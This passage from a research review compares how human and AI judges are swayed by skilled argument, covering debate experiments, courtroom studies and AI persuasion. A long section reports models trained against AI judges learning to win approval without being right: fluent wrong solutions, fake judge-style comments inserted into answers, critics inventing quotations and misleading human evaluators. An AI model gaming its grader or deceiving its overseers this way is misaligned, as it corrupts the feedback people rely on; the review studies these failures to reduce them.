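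In the four untreated debates, people usually chose the first speaker, while the models did so in 9 of 24 verdicts. The models' verdicts fit earlier findings that many AI judges favour the side that comes second. People and models may therefore have opposite position biases, but four debates are far too few to establish this.

### What people and models believed before a debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) measured what judges believed before and after reading a debate. For each question, the judge chose between a true statement and a false one, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The questions covered ten scientific and technical subjects, such as quantum computers and images of black holes. Human judges made 507 decisions, and AI judges made more than 75,000.

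The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no subject experts checked them. At least one answer is debatable. The researchers labeled as false a statement that the United States paid for research on supersonic airliners in the 1970s and then gave up, which is close to what happened.

People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards. These percentages imply that 38 of 92 people were right before and 53 after. In consultancy, where people heard only one side, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%), but people became more confident.

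Some of the gain after the debate may be luck. The group's accuracy started well below the 50% expected from guessing, while people in the other conditions started at 50% to 52%, so it would probably have risen a little anyway. But another 127 people read debates before discussing them in groups, and their accuracy rose from 52% to 63%. This gain was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, but accuracy across the two groups combined rose from about 47% to 61%, so debate probably helped.

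The table shows the results for people and the five commercial models. In the first test, the models relied on their training. In the second, their instructions assigned them a general belief about the subject, which was true half the time.

| Judge | Right before → after debate | Change in number of errors | With an assigned belief, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% → 57.6%* | −28% | – |
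| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4%* | −37% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | −43% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | +6% | 50.3% → 60.1%* |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | +11% | 53.8% → 60.9%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | +43% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

*Statistically significant change.

Three small open models also became less accurate when they relied on their own knowledge. Only the drop for Gemma 3 4B, from 72.3% to 47.5%, was significant.

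People had far more room to improve than the models did. They could have gained up to 59 percentage points, and Gemini 3 Flash only 7. This difference weakens the suggestion in the paper's title that people are better than models at using a debate. GPT-5.2 gained fewer points than people did, but it eliminated a larger share of its errors. All five commercial models also ended up much more accurate than the people.

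A judge who starts with more right answers also has more of them to lose. Suppose a confusing debate makes any judge toss a coin on a fifth of the questions. A judge who was right 85% of the time falls to 78%, and one who was right 41% of the time rises to 43%. The same confusion would therefore lower Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy and slightly raise people's.

Assigning beliefs lowered the models' starting accuracy to about 50%. People started near 50% because they were mostly unsure, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 was right 91% of the time when its assigned belief was true and 13% when it was false, which averages to 52%. The models were also instructed to answer from the assigned belief but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its answer may have been following the first part of that instruction, regardless of how it judged the arguments.

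Models with false beliefs sometimes recovered. In that condition, Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of correct answers rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%.

People's confidence after a debate was some guide to whether they were right. About 61% of all those who read a debate were right, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. But in Liu and colleagues' experiment, the most confident participants were right less than half the time. A human judge's confidence may therefore be a useful signal with some kinds of argument and useless with others.

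### Judging in groups

Carro and colleagues also tested panels, since several judges might correct one another's mistakes. When they combined people's answers by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident voters, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. The votes came from people who had taken part in the other conditions, so this isn't independent evidence that debate helps.

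Discussion after the debate did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards. People who discussed the question with two AI models went from 54.3% to 57.1%, not a significant change.

The AI panels had three or seven members with assigned beliefs, and the majority held either the true belief or the false one. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, 25% of the judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answer during discussion, compared with 8% of those in the majority. When these panels had to agree on an answer, 54% of the minority judges changed theirs, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

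Minority judges with the right answer had reported more confidence than those with the wrong answer, but they gave way more often. In panels of three, 25.8% of those with the right answer abandoned it, while 17.7% of those with the wrong answer corrected it. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%.

Carro and colleagues suggest that the wrong positions may have been more persuasive, or that models assigned a false belief held to it more firmly. If the second explanation is right, the difference is partly an effect of the instructions. The difference was also not significant in panels of three once the researchers accounted for confidence.

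The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models. In seven-member panels, 11.1% of correct minority judges gave in to the majority, compared with 27.8% of incorrect ones. Discussion raised these panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Each judge in the mixed panels also had a different invented personality, so the benefit may not come from using different models.

These judges deferred to each other after the advocates had finished. A group of identical AI judges can therefore abandon a right answer even when the advocate for the wrong side hasn't persuaded most of them.

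### Judges and a sympathetic defendant

The people in both experiments were online volunteers. *Judge AI* has the best comparison with professional judges because it repeats an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn ran with 31 US federal judges and later with 91 law students.

The case came from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A military leader had supplied forces that later committed atrocities, and the legal question was whether he was guilty only if he had specifically directed his help towards the crimes. Spamann and Klöhn varied whether the defendant regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation, or mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. They also varied whether an earlier decision by the same court supported upholding the conviction or reversing it. Every participant received a brief from each side.

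The judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant than that of the sympathetic one, and the earlier decision had no significant effect on them. The students followed the earlier decision and ignored the defendant's character. GPT-4o, which decided each of the four versions 25 times, behaved much like the students. When the defendant was sympathetic but the earlier decision supported conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, the students about 91% of the time and the judges 40%.

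None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. The size of the effect is very uncertain because there were only 31 judges and they had an hour to decide.

Newer models, which could read the whole file, gave mixed results. Of eight set-ups (four models at two settings each), three favoured the sympathetic defendant, one favoured the unsympathetic one, and four showed no effect. *Judge AI* suggests that GPT-4o may have missed the subtle personal details because it read only summaries of the longest documents. This seems unlikely, because those details were in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

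*Judge AI* argues against concluding that GPT-4o was the better judge, because human judges can depart from a rule to avoid a bad result, and because calling GPT-4o better would imply that students are better judges than professionals. The second reason is weak, since students could be better at ignoring remorse but worse at most other parts of the job.

### Why resisting sympathy isn't the same as resisting an advocate

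This experiment varied the defendant's character but not the quality of the lawyers. A judge can set aside remorse by applying the simple rule that remorse has no bearing on guilt. No similar rule works against a skilled argument, which consists of facts and law that the judge is supposed to consider.

A judge who follows legal texts closely might even depend more on the advocates, since a skilled advocate is more likely to find the text that helps. In Suttle and Lillis's experiment, arguments that relied on the wording of the law did best. GPT-4o could therefore favour the side with the better lawyer even when it ignores a defendant's remorse. An experienced judge might feel sympathy for the defendant but recognise when a clever brief makes a weak case.

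The two kinds of resistance overlap a little, because lawyers often try to make their clients sympathetic. That tactic wouldn't work for either side with a judge unmoved by sympathy, but an advocate's other skills could still sway the judge.

### How persuasive the advocates have become

Human judges may also face much stronger advocates than they are used to. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in the UK discuss political questions by text with either an AI model or a human persuader. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

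The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had paid time to prepare. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and the AI models moved opinions 4.6 points more than that. Many of the debaters then spent about eight hours practising with the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

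The human persuaders' disadvantage disappeared when the AI had to roughly match the length and speed of their messages. These limits also cut the AI's checkable factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false.

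The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from making more claims, some of them false, rather than from more elegant prose. A judge with time to check the claims would be better placed than these participants, who usually talked for about 14 minutes. The effect on opinions shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months, but a judge normally decides soon after hearing the arguments, before the effect would fade.

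The participants also gave their own opinions on political questions with no agreed answer, and nobody argued the other side. This makes the experiment closer to consultancy than to a trial. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test AI models as the audience, so their results don't show whether a model would have been harder to persuade.

### Which comparisons are sound?

The comparison between GPT-4o and the federal judges is fairly sound for the effect of sympathy alone, because both decided the same case with the same details changed. It provides little evidence about current models, whose decisions differ from one another, and none about the effect of skilled advocacy.

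Liu and colleagues' experiment is sound evidence that rhetoric can sway people even when they hear both sides. It can't show that models are generally easier to sway than people, because the researchers selected debates that swayed models. The gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 is more useful, since both judged the same debates. It suggests that the choice of model could matter more than the choice between a model and a person.

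Carro and colleagues' results support comparing the same judges before and after a debate, but people and models started with such different levels of knowledge that the points each gained are not a sound basis for ranking people above models.

It is therefore still unclear whether human judges are harder to sway with skilled argument than AI judges are. A better test would use new debates not selected by their effect on either group, and questions that people and models answer equally well before the debate. It would also need people who judge arguments for a living, because online volunteers may be much easier or harder to sway.

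## What happens when a model is trained to win over a judge?

Most of the advocates described so far had not practiced in front of the judge they faced. Training by AI feedback gives a model that practice. The same judge scores thousands of the model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind that score well.

Such training usually compares a small group of answers to the same question, often eight, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The algorithm uses only the scores, so it treats a wrong answer the same as a right one if the judge accepted both.

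Mistaken approval does the most damage on hard questions. Suppose the judge gives 1 point to each answer it accepts and 0 to the rest. If six of the eight answers are right and the judge also accepts a wrong one, the average score is 7/8, and the wrong answer is only 1/8 above it. If all eight are wrong and the judge accepts one, that answer is 7/8 above the average and is the only one the algorithm reinforces. This fits an experiment in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), where a small model learned to exploit its judges' flaws only on hard problems.

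Judge hacking means learning to win a judge's approval without being right more often. Persuasive wording had small average effects in the grading experiments, but this is limited reassurance because training keeps whatever works on the judge being used and drops the rest.

### An early result with human evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on automatic stand-ins for human approval, then gave people three to ten minutes to check the answers. Training hardly improved accuracy but made wrong answers more convincing. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% on questions about a long text, in one version of the experiment, and from 30% to 48% on programming problems.

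The trained models invented more believable evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the tests that the evaluators wrote.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later reported serious problems in the code for the reading experiment. The reward model, which scored the answers during training, never received the text. The model being trained received only a short extract, which usually didn't contain enough information to work out the answer. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, so training could mainly make it sound more convincing.

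Chandna and colleagues repeated one version of the experiment with the full text, a newer model and time to reason. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no reward hacking. The hacking also disappeared when they kept the newer model but cut the text again, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation. They didn't repeat the tests with people. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

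Wen and colleagues replied, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, that other developers also cut long texts, and that people short of time can't check long articles either. This fairly defends studying judges with limited information, but the experiment is weak evidence about training in which both the model and its judge can see the facts.

### How a judge comes to accept more wrong answers

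Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, gave the judges all the information they needed. Wang trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to win a fixed judge's approval for their solutions to school mathematics problems. The judge saw the problem and the solution, but not the correct answer, and had to give a one-word verdict without reasoning first. Wang tried 12 pairings of model and judge and tested the models on 200 problems they hadn't trained on.

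The table shows the smaller model's results with seven judges, whose names include their size in billions of parameters. The second column gives the chance that the judge, before training began, scored a random right answer above a random wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | Scores right answer above wrong one | Answers accepted, before → after | Answers correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
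| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 74% | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 76% | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76% | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 83% | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84% | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89% | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

With Qwen2.5 3B, for example, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell. A developer who saw only the judge's scores would have thought the model was improving quickly. Average accuracy never rose by more than about four points during training in any of the 12 pairings.

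When Wang replaced the judge with an answer key, the larger model's accuracy rose by about five points, so the judge had kept that model from improving. The smaller model made no clear gain even with the key, possibly because the training was too short for it. Unlike most of the judges, though, the key didn't make it worse.

In one example, Qwen2.5 7B, acting as the judge, accepted a wrong answer from the larger model. In the problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The model correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but then wrote that 5 + 8 + 28 = 31. The correct total is 41.

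Wang examined 220 answers that the judges had accepted but an automatic check had marked wrong. In 127 the model had planned the solution wrongly, in 54 it had made an arithmetic slip, and in 28 it had misread the problem. The accepted wrong answers were generally no longer than the rejected ones, so the models weren't exploiting a preference for length. They had become more likely to write fluent solutions with the kinds of mistake that the judges missed. The judges responded as if the solutions had improved, though the reasoning was no better and the prose was no more attractive in the usual sense.

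### Does a better judge protect against this?

Wang scored how deeply training fooled each judge by dividing the rise in the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by the largest rise possible. If a judge accepted 20% of wrong answers at first and 60% later, the share rose by 40 of a possible 80 points, for a score of 50%. With the smaller model, scores ranged from 37% for Qwen2.5 7B to 99% for OLMo 2 1B.

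Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less deeply. The correlation across the 12 pairings was −0.69, though the true value could plausibly range from −0.94 to −0.14. Within each family of models, the larger judge did better, but size did not predict performance well across families. Three judges of seven or eight billion parameters had depths of 37%, 67% and 85%.

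Two comparisons that Wang chose in advance suggest that a judge's ability matters more than its lead over the model in training. Qwen2.5 3B had a bigger lead over the smaller model than Qwen2.5 7B had over the larger one, yet the model learned to fool it about 3.5 times sooner. But 12 pairings are too few to separate the effect of ability from the effect of the lead, especially as the pairings share judges and models and each rests on only two to four training runs.

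The judges were also small and had no chance to check the sums. A current model that reasons before it decides would probably catch an error like 5 + 8 + 28 = 31. It could still have blind spots, but presumably in harder material, where people would also have more trouble noticing them.

### Training a critic against the model

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used larger models and competition mathematics, and also tested whether an opponent would help. In their version of debate, a generator writes a solution, a critic comments on it, and the judge reads both and decides whether the generator's final answer is right.

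The judge votes eight times, and the generator and critic are each rewarded with their share of the votes. If six votes favour the generator, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The critic therefore gains by exposing tricks or mistakes that would have won the generator votes. One model plays both roles and learns from both, while the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stays fixed. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model in training, from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash class, started slightly below that level but soon overtook it.

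Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. Training with an answer key reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. The two-point gain is modest, and the comparison uses four training runs with a critic, three without and one with the key. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate the certainty of the results by treating several answers to the same problem as independent.

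The difference after accuracy peaks matters more, because a developer who needs a judge usually has no answer key and so can't tell when to stop training. Without a critic, the judge's verdicts gradually became less reliable, and accuracy fell while rewards kept rising. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak.

The generator's tricks were much cruder in these runs than in Wang's. Without a critic, it learned to insert comments that looked like the judge's or the critic's words. About 90% of its answers contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the generator didn't learn to do this, but it still skipped steps and sometimes said that a problem was flawed.

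The model learned to exploit the judge even faster when Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions and asked for the better one. They had hoped that a right solution would expose a wrong one.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

These results depend on a word limit for critics, set at 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs. In early experiments without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer comments and soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's preference for longer text. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, add that accuracy collapsed. A generator that loses whatever it writes learns little from its rewards.

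The critic also has the advantage of replying second. It can adapt its attack to the solution, while the generator has to write something that will survive any attack. A word limit reduces this advantage but may also stop the critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

Even with the limit, the critic wasn't especially honest. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. Later it rarely conceded, because conceding lowered its reward. It pointed out steps the generator had skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the intended critic to a "highly motivated defense attorney" who argues the case regardless of guilt. They accept that it may lie, since developers would keep only the generator's first answer when they deploy the model. They were less happy with the actual critic's bold type, capital letters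 and talk of catastrophic flaws.

The critic behaved worse with a weaker judge, which had to answer in under 50 words without reasoning first. It invented quotations from the generator's solution, and the judge often accepted them as real. Letting the generator reply made the judge more reliable and raised accuracy, although the generator also resorted to writing in capitals and making accusations.

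Finding the truth and getting a judge to accept it were also different skills. Kenton and colleagues trained some critics with the answer key. Critics rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do so reasonably well. Those rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too random.

### When critics learn to mislead the judge

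Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026. That experiment also had a model learn mathematics by debating before a weaker judge, and the model's solutions became more accurate. But the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and judge hacking got worse during training.

Wells and colleagues used easier problems than Kenton and colleagues. Their model could solve most of them before training, and the judge could already assess most of the solutions. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, which made the task harder again. Kenton and colleagues' own model had more to learn about solving problems and finding mistakes, so a critic could gain more by becoming better at mathematics. They also used more capable models and trained all of the model's parameters.

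Nobody has changed these features one at a time, so we don't know which of them mattered. The two results may also be more similar than they look, since the critics in the more successful experiment also took over until the researchers limited the length of their output. In both cases, the generator could improve even while the critic behaved badly. That is enough if the only aim is a better generator, but it would do little to justify using a judge whose verdict is the final product, as in a legal dispute.

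It's also unclear how much of the benefit comes from training the critic. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* imitates training by having a model write up to 20 answers and keeping the one that does best with the judge. On ten programming questions, this raised the model's win rate but lowered its accuracy when there was no critic. Adding a critic removed the problem. Optimising the critic as well brought no statistically significant gain, but ten questions are too few to settle whether it helps. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in early tests that critics that didn't learn alongside the generator were no better than having none.

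### Which of a judge's errors does the model keep?

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, examined which of a judge's errors carry over when a model trained to satisfy that judge answers questions the judge never saw. In 814 runs, they trained models with seven or eight billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The models got 1 point for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and half a point for not answering.

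A judge's mistakes about single answers mostly did not carry over to new questions. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the model trained to win it over 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points, because the model had memorised particular wrong answers from training.

A judge's doubts about a whole kind of question had a much wider effect. The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire, that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly. One judge, on a strict setting, rejected 11 of those 12 answers. After training, when asked questions it had never trained on, the model refused to name 98% of the former states' capitals it had known. It still named the capitals of present-day countries. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly named 94% of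 the capitals it had been refusing to name.

To check that those 12 verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance changed only the verdicts, by hand. On a more lenient setting, the model refused 5% of the capitals when Yue and Vance accepted all 12 answers and 90% when they rejected all 12. The model also refused most of the capitals that its judge would have accepted. A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent this, because the judges tended to reject the same answers.

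Preferences about form spread too. When the researchers rewarded long answers, the model gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

These findings may seem to conflict with Wang's, in which judges accepted far more wrong answers to new problems. A likely explanation is that the model can reuse the form of a mathematics solution, while each wrong capital city is a separate error. The fake comments in Kenton and colleagues' experiment were also reusable, since they could go into any solution. Kenton and colleagues similarly suggest that a model may be able to exploit one weakness in a judge across many questions, while mathematical skills are more specific to each problem.

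Yue and Vance studied only short factual answers, and they built the list of former states themselves. An attempt to find the same effect in a different task was inconclusive. They also used a penalty that kept the models close to their original behaviour. Without it, answers to new questions changed much more.

### How far is this like learning a court's habits?

Galanter's repeat players also learn from case to case, much as a model in training learns from answer to answer. As with the lost capitals, a lawyer who has seen a judge reject several claims of one kind may stop bringing them, including good ones that the same judge would have accepted.

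The comparison with lawyers fails in several ways. Lawyers mostly have to work with the facts they are given, whereas a model in training can also win by getting the answer right. Kenton and colleagues' generator became better at mathematics before it started using tricks. A human judge may grow suspicious after hearing the same trick repeatedly, but a fixed AI judge doesn't remember having heard it before. Lawyers can also drop the habits they learned for one court when they appear in another, while a trained model keeps its habits with users who never asked for them.

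Such habits seem to work better on some other judges than on others. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models on their own verdicts about school mathematics, without letting them reason at length. The approval rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at 20%. The wrong answers also fooled judges from other model families, and a strict panel of judges from three families accepted 55% of them. In Wang's experiment, wrong answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen2.5 judge hardly ever fooled a Llama judge, but those that had fooled the larger Qwen2.5 judges sometimes did.

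The opponents also differ, since a company with long experience often faces someone who has never been to court, while the generator and critic in debate training get the same amount of practice. Kenton and colleagues pitted generators and critics from different stages of training against each other. During roughly the first 40% of training, a later generator tended to beat the same critic more often than an earlier one did. During the first quarter, later critics also did better against the same generator. But the versions were only a short stretch of training apart, and the later generators were also better at mathematics, so these results don't measure how much an advocate gains just from knowing the judge.

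## What can reduce the advantage of the better arguer?

The most direct remedy is to give the weaker side an equally good advocate. In the odds model from earlier, this brings the skill factor to 1, so only merit affects the odds.

### Lawyers or models for both sides

Since the Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *Gideon v. Wainwright*, American courts have had to provide lawyers for poor defendants in serious criminal cases. There is no general right to a lawyer in civil cases, which supporters call "civil Gideon". The eviction trials suggest that such a right would help many tenants, but it wouldn't make the advocates equally skilled. In Las Vegas and Philadelphia, which lawyer a defendant had affected the sentence, even though every defendant had one.

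According to *Judges in Lawyerless Courts* (Carpenter, Shanahan and colleagues, 2022), the legal scholar Benjamin Barton doubts that a civil right to counsel would live up to its promise, given how the right works in criminal courts. He would rather make civil courts simple enough to use without a lawyer.

Giving both sides the same AI model would cost much less, but it can still leave them unequally represented. In Suttle and Lillis's experiment, a model given the real lawyers' arguments tended to beat a copy of itself without them. A company's lawyers can give their model that kind of material, while a first-time litigant may not know which facts to mention.

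How unequal the parties would be in practice is unknown. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), no study of the UK justice system has measured how the effects of AI-assisted processes differ between groups of people. Earlier projects to move court processes online had uneven uptake, so some people might not use an AI model even if it were free.

### Judges who help

Courts can also ask judges to do more for people without lawyers. In *Haines v. Kerner* (1972), the US Supreme Court revived a prisoner's lawsuit and said that courts should hold complaints written without a lawyer to a less strict standard. This helps someone who words a good claim badly, but it does little for someone who leaves out a necessary fact.

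The Supreme Court went further in *Turner v. Rogers* (2011). A South Carolina court had jailed a father for not paying child support, and neither parent had a lawyer. The Supreme Court held that the state didn't have to give the father one, partly because a lawyer on one side could have made the case less fair to the other. But the state had to provide a fair procedure. For example, it could tell the father that the case turned on his ability to pay, give him a form to describe his finances, let him respond to questions about them, and have the judge make an express finding on whether he could pay. The form would help bring out the relevant facts, which is part of a lawyer's job.

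In practice, judges may give people without lawyers very little help. Carpenter and colleagues observed 11 judges in three American jurisdictions, in 357 hearings where at least one person had no lawyer. The hearings were about protective orders, which restrict contact by someone accused of abuse or stalking. One jurisdiction was a national leader in helping people without lawyers and trained its judges to do so, while another offered no such training.

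The researchers expected these differences to matter, but the judges behaved much alike. They used terms such as "prima facie case", rarely explained the law, and often refused to answer questions. They tightly controlled what people could say, and relied on the petitioner's written form to decide what to ask. Non-profit organisations helped petitioners with this form, while defendants had no similar help and could respond only at the hearing. So a judge can ask all the questions and still favour the side with the better-prepared document.

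Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the judges were unsure how much help they could ethically give and were under pressure to get through crowded dockets. They conclude that judges won't take on the new role without legal requirements, regular feedback and lighter workloads. They didn't measure how much the outcomes would have changed if judges had helped more. The unemployment trial couldn't show whether its judges' questioning made up for the lack of a lawyer.

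A developer could require an AI judge to ask both parties for missing facts, and a crowded docket wouldn't limit its time to do so. Suttle and Lillis's judges only read the arguments, so we don't know whether asking questions would have reduced the better advocate's advantage.

### Partisan advocates or an inquiring judge

When a judge investigates the case, the parties' skill matters less, but the judge may find less evidence than the parties would. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why one investigator may search poorly for evidence on both sides. Suppose investigators earn a reward only if their evidence changes the status quo. An investigator who has found evidence for one side would lose the reward by finding equally good evidence for the other, because the two would cancel out. Two advocates don't have this problem, since each gains by finding evidence for their own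 side. But each also has a reason to hide evidence that helps the opponent.

An AI judge doesn't need payment to keep searching, so this argument is weaker for AI. It still can't search records that only the landlord holds.

*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) makes a stronger case for advocates. In its model, hearing both parties is strictly better than having the arbitrator investigate, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. The advantage comes from the burden of proof. Suppose a landlord keeps careful records and a tenant doesn't, and neither produces evidence about whether the landlord gave notice on time. The arbitrator can count the lack of evidence against the landlord, who would probably have produced a record if there were one. An arbitrator who investigates alone and finds nothing can't make that inference.

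This rule makes the better-informed party's advantage count against it, but it works only if the arbitrator knows which party is better informed. It also doesn't help against a party that has the same evidence as its opponent but presents it better.

Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, find that neither adversarial nor inquisitorial procedure is always better. In their model, the parties know more than an inquiring judge, but the judge is impartial. A court that relies on the parties compares the most favourable piece of evidence from each, while an inquiring judge averages a neutral sample.

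When only one party can afford to consult many experts, the midpoint between the two parties' estimates shifts in that party's favor. Suppose experts' estimates of a loss are spread evenly between $0 and $100,000. If each party consults nine experts and presents only the most helpful estimate, the plaintiff's estimate will average $90,000 and the defendant's $10,000. The midpoint is $50,000, which is also the average of all the experts' estimates. If the defendant can afford only one expert, the defendant's estimate will average $50,000 and the midpoint will rise to $70,000. A judge who chose a few experts at random and averaged their estimates would get $50,000 on average, whatever the defendant could afford.

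Together, these models suggest that advocates do better than an inquiring judge when the parties hold the evidence and both have the resources to look for it. The judge does better when one side lacks those resources, provided the judge can find the evidence.

AI advocates can also follow a less partisan procedure. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested having two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of debating. This did 6.3% better than debate with the weakest judges, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse with two stronger groups. The stronger judges may have learned from the conflict. These figures come from only one pair of advocates. The parties to a real lawsuit also have less reason to cooperate.

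### Changing what an AI judge reads

Running each case in both orders takes little effort and exposes verdicts that depend on the order. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), even a fairly strong judge, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. But this check doesn't remove the better advocate's advantage, because that advocate is more skilled in either position. A court would also need another way to decide cases where the two verdicts differ.

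Rewriting both submissions in a common form targets presentation more directly, and should remove most of the advantage that formatting gives with AI judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five models pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one with markdown such as headings and lists. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the models chose the formatted answer 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human annotators.

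Rewriting the prose also reduces some biases. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 rewrote two models' answers in the same style before the models judged them. Measured self-preference fell from 18.7% to 7.2% for Llama 3.1 8B with an "attractive" style, and from 8.4% to 5.9% for Qwen2.5 7B with a humorous one. The remaining bias may come from the content.

Rewriting helped much less with mathematics answers by real students. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) took 72 answers that an AI judge had misgraded by at least two points and rewrote them in a standard format, keeping the students' reasoning. The judge still misgraded 64 of them by that much. It seems to have had trouble with how the students reasoned.

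None of these experiments involved a legal dispute. A useful test would be to rewrite the arguments from Suttle and Lillis's experiment in a single style and run the trials again. If the gap between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o shrank while every legal point stayed the same, presentation would explain the reduction. It would be hard to make sure that the rewriting model didn't drop or improve any of the points.

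Checking facts separately would address the different problem of advocates winning by saying something false. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) planted errors in lawyers' submissions to eight AI judges, which also had the correct record. The judges adopted the error in 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9%), though some may have remembered the real case rather than checked the record. Telling the judges they had a duty to check didn't change how often they adopted the error, but the share of rulings that explicitly corrected it rose from 9% to 25%. For Claude Opus 5, that share rose from 53% to 84%.

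In this experiment the judge did its own checking. The tool that marked genuine quotations in Khan and colleagues' debates is closer to a separate check. Neither experiment measured how much separate fact-checking would reduce a better advocate's advantage. Separate fact-checking would also miss an advocate who uses only true but unrepresentative facts.

### Training a judge to resist only bad arguments

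Developers can also try to make the judge harder to mislead. Warnings about persuasion had mixed results in the grading experiments. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) reported more success with an instruction to "maintain correct answers even when presented with persuasive arguments". The instruction improved GPT-4o mini's resistance by up to 56.3 percentage points on one set of medical questions, but the researchers still considered such instructions insufficient as a defence. They also explored training models on examples in which persuasion had changed the models' answers.

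Training models to judge can make them more robust in general. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared six models trained specifically to judge with the models they came from, and most of the six were more robust.

But a steadier judge isn't necessarily more accurate. Suppose a judge is initially right in 60 of 100 cases, then hears an argument for the opposite answer in each. If it never changes its mind, it ends with 60 right answers. Suppose a second judge starts with the same answers, but the arguments persuade it to change 10 right answers to wrong ones and 20 wrong answers to right ones. It ends with 70 right answers.

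Training would therefore need to include both kinds of example and reward the judge for a correct final answer, whether or not it changed its mind. None of the experiments above shows that such training makes an AI judge's decision depend less on which advocate is arguing.

### Would a panel help?

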